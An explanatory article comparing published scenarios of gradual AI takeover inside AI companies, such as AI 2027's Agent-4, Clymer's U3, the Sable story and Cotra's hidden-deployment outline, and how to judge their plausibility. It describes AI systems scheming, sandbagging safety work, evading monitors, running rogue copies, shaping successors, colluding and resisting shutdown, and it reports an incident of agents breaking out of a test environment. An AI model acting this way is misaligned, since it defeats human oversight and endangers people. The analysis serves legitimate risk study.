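# Scenarios in which a company's AI gradually takes control, and how to judge them

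## What a gradual AI takeover scenario is

A gradual takeover scenario is a published story in which an AI gains control through steps that each seem tolerable or go unnoticed at the time. The AI usually works inside the company that built it. It takes over more and more of the company's research, evades the people who are supposed to monitor it, effectively runs the company, and finally gains power over states. AI researchers and forecasters have written most of these stories, some as predictions and some to identify where people could still intervene.

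One of the simpler examples is Ajeya Cotra's 2022 paper *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, which describes a company called Magma that trains a single model, Alex, to do scientific research. Alex looks safe in every test. Magma then connects hundreds of thousands of copies to the internet and sets them to work on better chips, robots and AI software, and the results make the copies more capable and more numerous. Soon Magma's staff can't follow the work, so they judge it by crude signs, such as whether profits are rising and whether people seem better off. Alex behaved well in the lab because that earned high scores, and the copies seize control once they are strong enough to succeed. In Cotra's scenario, Magma would probably have thought it was releasing Alex responsibly.

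### The terms

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a programmer's command line. AutoGPT, an early and weak agent, shows the basic mechanism. As Scott Alexander explains on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a user gives the program a goal, such as opening an online T-shirt shop. The language model GPT-4 writes a list of steps. The program then feeds each step back to the model as a new instruction, along with a summary of progress. Later agents are far more capable but still work in a similar loop.

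Internal deployment is a company's use of an AI for its own work, often before the public can use it. Oversight is the people, rules and tools the company uses to watch that AI and correct or stop it. A rogue deployment occurs when copies of the AI run on the company's computers without the company's knowledge or outside its control. METR, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, assessed this risk for agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

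An AI is misaligned if its aims differ from those its developers meant it to have. Developers can fail to notice this because they train a model's behaviour rather than writing its aims line by line. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that can write down the rules it wants its model to follow and train the model on them, but cannot check whether the training worked. A model that seems honest may have learned to be honest only about what its testers can check.

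Misalignment can be mundane and visible, as when a model flatters its users. Scheming is a narrower and much worse kind of misalignment, in which an AI hides its misaligned aims from people so it can pursue them later.

Takeover means that AI systems gain control that people cannot take back. News reports about AI "going rogue" usually concern something much smaller. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, an Associated Press explainer (Veiga, 2026), applies the phrase to any agent that acts beyond its assigned task. This includes the OpenAI agents that got out of a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Some researchers think even this use of "rogue" is misleading, because the agents were pursuing goals that people had set. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the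 computer scientist Vishal Misra, who blamed lax security. The same article reports a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Such a swarm could attack power grids and banks but would still be some way from commanding armies and police.

### How it differs from other AI catastrophes

In the older and better-known story, one AI takes over suddenly, improving so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind before they can respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, places Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and several other writers on AI risk in this tradition. According to Alexander, the gradual scenario differs in assuming that progress is continuous, so no single model gets the chance to jump to the far technological frontier. Instead, people hand over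 "more and more of the levers of civilization" to AIs that are each only a little better than the last. Unlike a sudden takeover, this leaves room for warnings and for recovery from early mistakes.

In these scenarios, the AI gradually gets into a position to take control, but the takeover itself can be abrupt. Alexander expects the whole process to take only three or four years. In Cotra's scenario, the AI, Alex, waits and then carries out a swift coup.

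*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a quite different scenario despite the similar name, in which people lose influence without any AI plotting to take it. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of national income, so firms have to hire people and please them as customers. If machines do the work more cheaply, people lose their wages, and with them the spending that steers the economy. A state funded by taxes on AI profits then has little reason to represent its citizens. Anyone who resists, for example by keeping humans in charge of a firm, loses out to competitors who don't.

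If engineers could reliably give every AI exactly the aims its developers intended, a gradual takeover by a misaligned AI would be impossible, but gradual disempowerment could continue. This is why Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems is not sufficient. The two can still reinforce each other, since a state that already depends on AI for its revenue and administration is easier for a scheming AI to capture.

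In an AI-enabled coup, the plotters are people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers and officials, who can refuse. An AI workforce loyal to one person would remove that check. The paper adds two further dangers: AI systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having sole access to the most powerful systems. It describes a path from a company to a state that is close to the one in takeover stories. A chief executive replaces staff with obedient AIs and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation passes the loyalty on until it reaches systems that the military uses.

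A gradual AI takeover differs from a coup by a company's chief executive in that the AI gains power for its own aims rather than the executive's. A real case might involve both. Forethought points out that coup leaders could unwittingly rely on misaligned AIs, succeed for a while, and then lose power to them.

### From the treacherous turn to dated scenarios

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the central idea, which he called the "treacherous turn", in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A weak AI whose aims conflict with its makers' does best by behaving well. Its makers take the good behaviour as a sign of safety and give it more freedom. Once it is too strong to stop, it acts on its own aims. Nearly every later story keeps this idea. It makes safety hard to show by testing, because an unsafe AI waiting for its chance would pass the same tests as a safe one.

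In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) describes a more gradual failure in two parts, and says that a malicious AI surprising its creators is probably not how things will go wrong. In the first part, AI gets very good at whatever people can measure. Police forces use it to reduce reported crime, which is easier than reducing crime itself, and companies use it to find ever better ways to show a profit. Human judgement gradually loses its influence over where society is heading, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

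In the second part, training happens to produce systems that seek influence. These systems would score well, since being useful and harmless is a good way to gain influence, and people would rely on them more and more. Then a war or a serious cyberattack might set off a chain of failures from which people could not recover. Christiano also explained that there might be no warning, because if people are good at fixing small failures, they may see no medium-sized ones before the large one.

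In the discussion under the post, Carl Shulman, another researcher, complained that the word "influence" led readers to imagine persuasive machines and overlook robot armies. Christiano agreed that the word was misleading and said that control of the military was a central example of what he meant. A scenario has to end with the AI holding this kind of hard power, the ability to compel by force, to explain why people couldn't simply take control back.

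Cotra's 2022 story moved the scenario into a single company, Magma, and explained how training could produce the treacherous turn. In the story, Magma trains a model called Alex by having people score its work. People make mistakes, so misleading them sometimes earns a higher score than being honest. A model that understands its training well enough to spot and exploit these cases will score higher than one that is always honest, so training pushes Alex towards exploiting them. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". If Magma catches and punishes misbehaviour, Alex may well learn to avoid only the misbehaviour that people could catch.

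The main disagreement is over whether training really works like this. Christiano had already pointed out, as a reason for hope, that training changes a model in small steps, so the model might settle into roughly the right aims before it is sophisticated enough to fake them. Some people Cotra spoke to argued similarly that honesty is a simpler or more natural strategy for a model to learn. She was not persuaded, because she thought it would be odd to rely on a training method being strong enough to produce a world-changing scientist yet too weak to find the strategy that scores best. Neither side could settle this in 2022 by argument alone.

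From 2025, the stories include dates and numbers. *AI 2027*, whose lead author Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, describes the near future a few months at a time and gives figures for computing power, revenue and the speed of research. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies, governments and AIs, and on comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote each period in turn until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. The dates let readers compare the scenario with real events, which is an advantage over the earlier stories. Kokotajlo's group (the AI Futures Project) and others have since published variants. In the group's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), for instance, the fictional company OpenBrain has two rivals only a month behind it.

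### Why the story happens inside an AI company

The failures Christiano described were spread across the whole economy. But he added that if AI progress became fast enough, the same problems would occur inside an AI lab, because the technology wouldn't have time to spread first. The later writers mostly assume fast progress, so they set their stories in a lab.

An AI working inside the company also avoids several obstacles that an escaped AI would face. Its job already gives it computers to run on and access to the code, while an escaped AI would have to find computers and avoid discovery. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team concludes that the model Agent-2 might manage this if it escaped, but how well it would do over the following weeks is in doubt.

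The AI's job may also include building its successor. Cotra describes three ways in which the work of Alex's copies increases what they can do: better chips allow more copies, the money they earn buys more hardware, and their AI research lets each copy get more done. *AI 2027* gives figures for the effect of AI on research. Early in the story, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI, and with Agent-2 it goes three times as fast. An AI that does this research is also well placed to influence the next model, including its aims.

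People have the most control over an AI while it is inside the company. As long as Alex is in the lab, Magma's engineers can easily shut it down or go back to an older version. So a story in which the takeover starts there has to include a failure of oversight where it should be strongest.

### What the authors claim for their stories

Not all of these scenarios are meant as forecasts, but readers often treat them that way.

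*AI 2027* is a forecast that aims for predictive accuracy and is presented as a "best guess". It compares the task to predicting how a third world war would go, and it treats the part after 2026 as much less certain than the part before it. A note added in November 2025 says that 2027 had been the team's single most likely year for AI that can match people across the board, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Co-author Eli Lifland defended the level of detail in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said that vague statements are more likely to come true, but that it is valuable to work through a specific hypothesis even if it is unlikely.

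In her 2022 story, Cotra thought a takeover more likely than not if three assumptions all held: companies race to build the most powerful models they can, training on human feedback is enough to produce a model like Alex, and companies take only basic precautions against takeover. She found the second plausible. She adopted the other two as a starting point for discussion, without believing they were true, and said the story was very unlikely to happen exactly as written. Evidence that companies take more than basic precautions would therefore make the outcome less likely without showing that her reasoning was wrong.

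By August 2026, Cotra was basing her argument on an actual event, the Hugging Face incident. She now works at METR on threat models for loss of control, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, and co-wrote an independent investigation into the incident with two others. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, marked as her personal view, she called it a major warning shot. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes her as saying that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", by a route that starts with taking over the AI company. The figure is her judgement of how far the agents' conduct had already gone towards a takeover, not the probability that one will happen.

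*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's next large scenario, describes what Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) think should happen. It was published in July with the subtitle *Plan A*. In the story, the American and Chinese governments step in and delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Without that intervention it would have arrived in 2030, so 2040 is not the group's new forecast. The group considers the plan plausible enough to aim for. One reader, Csaba Tóth, replied that they had underrated politics. According to Tóth, the plan seems to assume that American leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028, and it leaves out the possibility that the government takes over the AI companies.

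## Four published scenarios and the steps they share

### Agent-4 at OpenBrain

*AI 2027* has two endings, "race" and "slowdown", with the same plot up to October 2027. The takeover happens in the race ending.

OpenBrain concentrates on AIs that are good at AI research, because automating that research should put it further ahead of its competitors. Its American rivals start out three to nine months behind, and in mid-2026 the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind. Agent-1 helps OpenBrain's programmers. By January 2027 Agent-2 is nearly as good as the best human engineers at setting up and running experiments, so each researcher manages a team of AIs. OpenBrain does not release Agent-2. The only people who know how capable it is are the team working on it, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen American officials and some Chinese spies. In February China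 steals the model. The theft strengthens both sides' sense that they are in an arms race, which works against every later proposal to slow down.

Agent-3 follows in March and codes better than any human. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. Agent-3 is also harder to oversee than the language models of 2025, which worked through hard problems by writing out their reasoning in words developers could read. Agent-3 instead passes long lists of numbers back to itself, which carry far more information than words but are hard for people to interpret. AI 2027 calls this "neuralese".

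Agent-3 makes up data less often as its honesty training continues. The safety team can't tell whether the model has become more honest or just better at lying. By June most OpenBrain staff have nothing useful to add to the research, although the work would go only half as fast without any humans. Agent-3 also advises the company's leaders on dividing up resources and dealing with the government, and they rely on it more as its short-term advice turns out well.

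Agent-4, which appears in September, is the first model in the story that schemes. Each copy is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies running at about 50 times human speed do a year of work every week. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. A small part dealt with honesty, but outside a few checkable areas, an answer that only looked honest scored as well as an honest one. Agent-4 ends up wanting to continue its research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown, and it understands that OpenBrain wants something else. It plans to stay where it is, do its job, and build the next model, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than the company. To protect the plan, it deliberately does poor work on the small part of safety research that might expose it. Meanwhile, OpenBrain has put Agent-4 in charge of the company's cybersecurity.

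OpenBrain finds signs of this. Agent-3, which tests Agent-4, discovers that adding random noise to Agent-4's network improves its results on some safety tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to do them badly. Tools that detect what a model is thinking about also show Agent-4 thinking about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. Each finding could have an innocent explanation, but the safety team writes a memo asking the company to stop using Agent-4 until the team knows more. In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the New York Times, Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials.

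The worried researchers tell the committee that the project depends on an AI that may be working against it. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. As a compromise, the chief executive proposes giving Agent-4 more safety training and monitoring it more closely while the work continues at almost full speed. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

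In *AI 2027*, the extra training removes the warning signs but doesn't change Agent-4's aims. Agent-4 finishes Agent-5 in November and gives it a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is cheaper to run than the two models before it. OpenBrain sees little sense in paying more for a less capable monitor, so the old and badly outmatched Agent-2 does most of the monitoring. Agent-5 learns from the company's internal messages what would alarm or reassure the committee, and makes sure that only reassuring evidence turns up. The committee gives it more freedom, including work with the military. China, now three months behind, offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the President decides to carry on.

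By December cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to Agent-5 directly, and most of them do so for hours every day. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could still switch it off, so it sticks to giving slanted advice and trading favours. It breaks rules only when it is extremely sure that nobody will find out. A few critics warn that it is gathering power, but not many people listen, partly because earlier predictions of AI disasters have not come true. Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe December as probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of keeping control.

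In 2028 Agent-5 controls all of OpenBrain's computers. It still asks permission for major decisions and almost always gets it. DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned, works out what Agent-5 is doing, and the two agree to support each other against people. Each persuades its own country's generals that the other country is building terrifying weapons. Both countries hand military work to their AIs and open special zones where AI plans the factories, and by the end of the year these zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace deal under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Consensus-1 serves the two AIs and no longer has a rival, but people take the deal for a diplomatic triumph. For a while they live in luxury. In mid-2030, when people have become an obstacle to its expanding factories, Consensus-1 kills almost all of them with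 biological weapons.

The slowdown ending branches off when the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 communicate, brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, and questions copies in isolation. The copies contradict one another, which exposes the plan, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. The replacement, Safer-1, speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it reasons in English that the staff can read, so they would quickly notice any serious plotting. Humans keep control in this ending, although in practice only a small group of executives and officials holds it.

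### U3 at OpenEye

In February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* came out, AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, a shorter and faster story set at a company called OpenEye. He introduces it as a worst nightmare that is disturbingly plausible, and says it is not a prediction.

OpenEye's model U2 can operate a computer for its users. The next model, U3, improves quickly through training on problems, and OpenEye uses it for AI research, including research to improve U3 itself. U3 gradually stops reasoning in language that people can follow. Some staff are uneasy, but competitors are close and U3 appears to behave well, so the company continues. By then U3 has aims of its own. It quietly gains control of the computers it runs on, and the company's monitoring no longer shows staff what U3 is really doing.

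Up to this point the plot resembles that of *AI 2027*. But while the AI in that scenario spends years making itself indispensable to governments, U3 establishes copies of itself outside OpenEye. The United States and China go to war, and U3 uses biological weapons against a weakened humanity. A small number of people survive under its control.

### Sable, which leaves early

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the story of Sable in three chapters of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). They argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like present methods.

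In the scenario from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as summarised in SuperSummary's study guide, a company called Galvanic has just finished training an AI called Sable. Sable has a humanlike long-term memory, thinks better the more machines it runs on, and reasons in lists of numbers. Galvanic tests it overnight on hard mathematics problems, using 200,000 specialised chips for 16 hours. Within an hour, Sable has developed a way of thinking so different that the company's safety tools no longer recognise thoughts about escape. It has no direct internet access, but it knows that Galvanic will train it further on that night's work, so it shapes the work to make the training pass its plan on to later copies. One of the problems is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous question about prime numbers that was open when the book came out. Sable could prove it but doesn't, because a proof would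 attract too much attention.

The engineers are pleased with the results in the morning. Days later they release Sable to corporate customers, and the copies running on the customers' networks begin to coordinate. To gain independence, they first steal the model from Galvanic and set up a permanent copy on about 2,000 chips that nobody monitors. Sable escapes within days of forming its plan, before Galvanic has handed it any of the company's own research.

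Sable returns to Galvanic once, breaking in to replace a smaller model, Sable-mini, with a version it designed itself, which Galvanic then releases to the public. Over the following months, Sable gathers money and human helpers, promotes work on robots, and sabotages rival AI companies. It then causes an epidemic. Doctors need Sable-mini to work out a treatment for each patient, so the world devotes all its AI chips to running it. According to SuperSummary, a tenth of the world's population dies in the first six months, and the shortage of workers ends any resistance to automation. Robots gradually replace the dead. After three years, Sable finally understands its own workings well enough to redesign itself. It quickly becomes superintelligent, and what it then does to the planet kills everyone.

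The book presents only its ending as a prediction. It compares the situation to playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, where you can't predict the moves but can easily predict who will win. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, explains that the story tries to depict an especially slow and comprehensible path among the plausible ones. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could then have gone straight from the overnight test to superintelligence.

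### Cotra's hidden deployment

Ajeya Cotra put forward her sequence in August 2026, after investigating the Hugging Face incident. It is an outline, without named companies or a plot. Her longest explanation of it is on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

Cotra's scenario starts with a company's AI agents that are motivated to cheat because they have a strong drive to score well, even on tasks they can't complete honestly. If they gain enough access to the company's systems, they can start extra agents that no human knows about and have them look for better ways to cheat. Cotra imagines between a hundred and perhaps ten thousand of these extra agents, using a small fraction of the company's computing power.

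Meanwhile, the company is handing over its AI research as fast as it can, and a new model comes out every few weeks. The rogue agents try to recruit each one. If they have got further into the company's systems, they might also tamper with a new model's training to make it more loyal to them. More capable recruits are better at hiding and expanding the rogue deployment. The group started out trying to cheat on tasks, but in time its main aim becomes keeping itself going.

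In this sequence, nobody has to vote to carry on, because usable evidence may never reach anyone. Cotra points out that the company would use AI agents to investigate anything suspicious, and the rogue agents could interfere with them. A corrupted investigator might leave out the worst findings or contradict itself, but staff reading thousands of pages of AI-written analysis would probably blame sloppiness, since ordinary agents make the same mistakes. Cotra says that her own investigation relied heavily on the model GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' records and had no protection against that model lying.

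As the company passes more of its operations to AI, the rogue agents come to control it. By then, armies and governments use the company's models for essential work. Cotra expects countries will eventually need AI strategists, drone forces and robots to stay competitive, and an AI in that position could seize hard power. She doesn't describe the seizure or say what happens to people afterwards.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, she thought it quite likely that agents could set up a lasting hidden deployment within six months, unless security improved dramatically. She is much less certain about when AI will come to dominate AI research. She said slower progress would give people more chances to notice, but it wasn't obvious that they would catch the agents even if everything took twice as long.

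### The six steps

These plots have a common structure of six steps, although only Cotra's outline includes all of them in full.

| Step | *AI 2027*, race ending | Clymer's U3 | Sable | Cotra's sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The company hands AI research to its AI | Agent-1 to Agent-4 take over the coding, then the research | U3 does research that improves U3 | Skipped: Galvanic tests Sable on mathematics | The company hands research over as fast as it can |
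| 2. The AI has aims its makers did not intend | Agent-4 wants to keep researching, grow and avoid shutdown | U3 forms aims of its own in training | Sable seeks knowledge and efficient use of resources | Agents want to cheat, then to keep their group going |
| 3. It gains a hidden foothold | Partly: Agent-4 has hidden plans but works from its official job | U3 controls the computers it runs on | A copy runs on outside computers soon after release | Unmonitored agents run inside the company |
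| 4. People do not notice or do not stop it | Staff notice, and the committee votes to go on | Uneasy staff carry on | The safety tools miss it and the engineers are pleased | Staff take the signs for ordinary errors |
| 5. It shapes its successors and runs the company | Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which comes to run OpenBrain | U3 directs its own improvement from inside OpenEye | Partly: Sable replaces Sable-mini but never runs Galvanic | Rogue agents recruit new models and gain the company |
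| 6. States depend on it and lose power to it | Officials and armies rely on Agent-5 | Mostly skipped: war and disease break the states | Partly: an epidemic makes the world depend on Sable-mini | Armies depend on the AI, which can then seize power |

The Sable scenario fits the pattern least well. OpenBrain has been handing its research to AIs for months by the time Agent-4 arrives, and Agent-4 is soon given the company's cybersecurity work too. Sable has no such position at Galvanic, so it must be capable enough to get past the company's defences after a single night. *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of the book, identifies this kind of jump as a major element of the Sable chapters. The reviewer calls it fast takeoff, meaning a sharp rise from below human ability to above it on most or all intellectual tasks, and objects that Yudkowsky and Soares spend very little space justifying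 their account of how such AIs will come about. Their story can still be slow in the sense they intended, since Sable takes three years to become superintelligent, but the sharp jump comes at the beginning, when Galvanic would need time to react. A scenario needs such a jump if it leaves out the first step; otherwise, steadier progress is enough.

### What the stories can't do without

Each story contains many details that readers could dispute without affecting the outcome. A key assumption is different, because the story stops without it.

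| Step | Key assumption | Details that could change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI can do most of the research, and the company lets it do so faster than people can check | Dates, numbers of copies, exact speed-up, which rival is close behind |
| 2 | Training produces lasting aims that conflict with the developers' and that power would serve | What the aims are |
| 3 | Copies of the AI can work together towards those aims without the company seeing it | Secret or official copies, inside or outside the company, unreadable reasoning |
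| 4 | The people who could stop the AI lack convincing evidence, or have evidence and carry on | The memo, the leak, the committee and its vote |
| 5 | The AI can make more capable models serve its aims | Whether it designs, recruits or replaces them |
| 6 | The AI's position gives it physical force that people can't overcome, and no equally capable AI defends them | The treaty, the war, the epidemic, human extinction |

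In *AI 2027*, AI goes from doing most of an engineer's job to outperforming all humans at everything within a year. Kokotajlo and his co-authors consider this roughly their median guess, but think it could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower. The scenario's first step is less fragile than these numbers suggest, because the plot would still work at a slower pace as long as the staff lost track of the work. The plot depends more on having a close competitor, though that competitor could just as easily be American. OpenBrain's leaders might well have paused Agent-4 if DeepCent had been two years behind, since its closeness is half of the argument for carrying on.

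In the second step, the stories give their AIs quite different aims, but the differences hardly affect the plot. Agent-4 likes research and Cotra's agents want to pass their tests, but in both cases more computing power helps and shutdown gets in the way. Misalignment doesn't always lead to scheming. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 is already misaligned but doesn't scheme against anyone. It even makes some effort to give Agent-4 the aims OpenBrain wants, and fails for much the same reasons as the human staff. *AI 2027* supposes that individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind shutdown, because it happens to them all the time, and that the wish to survive belongs to the collective, as it might in a human organisation. It describes all this as very uncertain and says there is no consensus in the literature about what aims such systems would have.

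The hidden foothold can be almost anywhere. Agent-4 never tries to escape. *AI 2027* argues that it would lose more than it gained by escaping, because OpenBrain would eventually notice and stop trusting it with the next model. The scenario acknowledges that this could be wrong, and that an AI might prefer to leave if it found successors hard to control, expected a hurried company to respond weakly, or wanted to act without human approval. Cotra also considers deployments outside the company plausible, but worries most about those inside it, where the computing power and the new models are. Sable's case fits this, since outside Galvanic it starts again with a hundredth of the chips it had in the overnight test.

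The authors disagree more about how much the story depends on unreadable reasoning. *AI 2027* says that misalignment would be much easier to notice if the AIs that first automate AI research still reasoned in mostly honest English, and that the story would then be "importantly different and more optimistic". But AI in Context removed the unreadable reasoning from its 40-minute video about Sable. Its list of changes, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the video's Sable reasons in words, runs as many separate copies rather than one mind, and has no special long-term memory. AI in Context made some of these changes to keep the video simple, and others to show that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough for a takeover. These positions are compatible if the underlying assumption is that monitoring fails, since unreadable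 reasoning is only one way for that to happen. A scenario without it has to explain the failure differently. In Cotra's outline, for example, the agents reason in English "for now", but they produce too much for people to read, and the AIs that read it for them may not be reliable.

On the fourth step, Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* that the carelessness of the company and of people in general is "one of the weakest points in the story". A sufficiently cautious company would have seen the warning signs and shut Sable down. The two writers kept the carelessness partly because they expect real companies to blunder even more, and partly because a story about a more careful company, with a smarter AI escaping later, would have been harder to write. They don't think delay alone would change the ending. In *If the story started later, would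 the world be better prepared?* they say extra time helps only if people use it to change course, for instance by improving the internet's security or making laboratories check what DNA they produce.

They also write that the moment when Galvanic continues despite the warning signs is, in a sense, the point of no return. *AI 2027* has the same kind of moment in the committee's vote, where its two endings separate. The story could do without the vote, because Kokotajlo and his co-authors think it very plausible that OpenBrain would never have caught Agent-4, which would have left nothing to vote on. By including the memo and the leak, they made their AI's task harder than necessary. They also made the race ending depend on a good deal of human stubbornness, since six of the ten committee members choose to continue even though the danger is on the front page. Cotra's version needs no such decision,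 but it does need the signs to stay scattered for months while a growing number of agents take part.

The fifth step requires Agent-4 to give Agent-5 the aims it wants, which OpenBrain can't reliably do with Agent-4. *AI 2027* acknowledges this difficulty. Agent-4 starts with the same poor understanding of how AI aims work as its makers, but it has 300,000 researchers running at about 60 times human speed, while OpenBrain has about ten human specialists and a weaker AI whose judgement they can't trust. Agent-4 also sets itself an easier task. It builds Agent-5 to protect Agent-4 and leave the details for later, without working out what all its own conflicting wishes amount to.

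Sable takes three years to overcome the same obstacle. According to SuperSummary, it finds that ordinary training would change its goals, and it isn't intelligent enough to redesign itself by hand. If controlling a smarter successor is as hard for an AI as it is for people, an AI in Agent-4's position might lose out to its successor, or hold back the research to avoid that. Cotra's agents have it easier in their simplest case because they only have to persuade a finished model to join them. That works only if the new model is open to persuasion, so her scenario depends more on each generation having similar faults.

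The last step doesn't depend on which weapons the AI uses or whether it kills people, but physical force matters. People in *AI 2027* have lost control long before Consensus-1 kills anyone, and the story would still be a takeover if it had left them alone. Yet Agent-5 holds back from a coup in December 2027 because people can still switch it off, and it considers itself safe only once there are armies of robots and drones. Clymer's U3 and Sable weaken humanity directly, which lets them skip most of the politics but leaves far fewer people to help keep their computers and power supply running.

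A story with just one powerful AI could leave out the deal with the Chinese AI, but the deal's purpose in the plot is harder to do without. DeepCent's AI is the only one that really understands what Agent-5 is doing, and if it had been loyal to its makers, it could have told them. The story therefore needs every AI capable of seeing through the plan to be absent, powerless or complicit. Sable sabotages its potential rivals, and the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defends having only one AI as smart as Sable, partly because this is realistic. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra on the Dwarkesh Podcast, suggested that a wider variety of models, specifically open-source ones, might make it more likely that one of them would report a conspiracy. Cotra doubted that open-source models could keep the leading systems in check, because they would be much less capable.

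## What a scenario must show to count as plausible

Takeover scenarios are written for different purposes, and the evidence a scenario needs depends on its purpose. If AI progress runs two years late, that counts against a forecast with dates but hardly affects a warning about where fast progress could lead. A reader therefore has to identify a scenario's purpose before checking its key assumptions.

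### Four claims and their tests

The weakest claim is that a takeover could happen as described. This only requires that no step in the scenario be impossible, and little follows from it because many things could happen.

Calling a scenario plausible means claiming that some evidence supports each key assumption and that the assumptions could all hold together. Two conflicting scenarios can both be plausible. For example, Agent-4 stays at OpenBrain because it would lose too much by escaping, while Sable leaves Galvanic within days, and a reader could reasonably find both believable.

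A claim that a takeover is likely needs a probability, which means weighing the story against everything that might happen instead. Calling a story a best guess is a much weaker claim, because the story only has to be more likely than any other single story. If the next few years could go in a thousand different ways, the most likely one might still have only a one per cent chance. The AI Futures Project concedes in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* that a best guess about the future "might still not be that likely".

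A scenario can also be useful for planning even if it is fairly unlikely. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) say that decisions about which risks deserve resources should weigh how severe and how plausible the harm is, and whether workable safeguards exist. A scenario is more useful if the same precautions would also help in other futures, since events will almost certainly not follow it in detail.

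The stories described so far make different mixtures of these claims, so each calls for a different test.

| Work | What its authors claim | A fair test |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | A best guess at what will happen | Compare its dates and events with the record, then ask how probable the whole path is |
| Cotra's 2022 story | A takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold | Check the reasoning from the assumptions, and separately whether they are true |
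| Clymer's U3 story | Disturbingly plausible, but not a prediction | Look for evidence for each key assumption |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | A prediction of the ending, with Sable's route as an illustration | Judge the general argument for the ending |
| *AI 2040* | A plan worth aiming for | Ask whether governments could carry it out and whether it would help |

Yudkowsky and Soares predict only the ending of their scenario, so a flaw in Sable's route to it doesn't refute their prediction. For the same reason, the route can't count as evidence for that ending.

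### What futures studies mean by plausible

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for the future without forecasting it. Analysts write a few credible, contrasting futures, and an organisation works out how it would respond to each. According to *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on generating such scenarios, the method became prominent at the oil company Shell in the early 1970s. Shell's planners considered futures ranging from oil producers restricting supply to no crisis at all. They did not assign probabilities, because that would have required a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, and they thought that over a long period some outcomes would be ones nobody had yet imagined.

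*Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) defines a scenario as sufficiently plausible if it contains enough evidence for people to consider it "occurrable". Any number of scenarios can meet this threshold.

The economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed measuring how surprised a person would be if something happened, which makes the contrast with probability clearer. The probabilities of competing outcomes must add up to 100%, so raising one means lowering another, but levels of surprise have no fixed total. A person might be unsurprised by any of ten outcomes, although only one of them can happen. In *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, Derbyshire argues that Shackle's theory supports planners' preference for plausibility and their interest in extreme outcomes.

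Detail also makes it hard to assign a probability to a story. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) gives the example of a set of energy scenarios that each specify a future electricity price. The real price is very unlikely to follow any of them exactly, so putting a probability on one is difficult and arguably meaningless. Planners can instead ask about a range, such as a high, medium or low price. Takeover stories can be broadened in the same way. The chance that a committee will vote 6–4 in October 2027 to keep using a suspect AI is close to zero, but we can't infer from that how often companies would keep using an AI after a serious warning.

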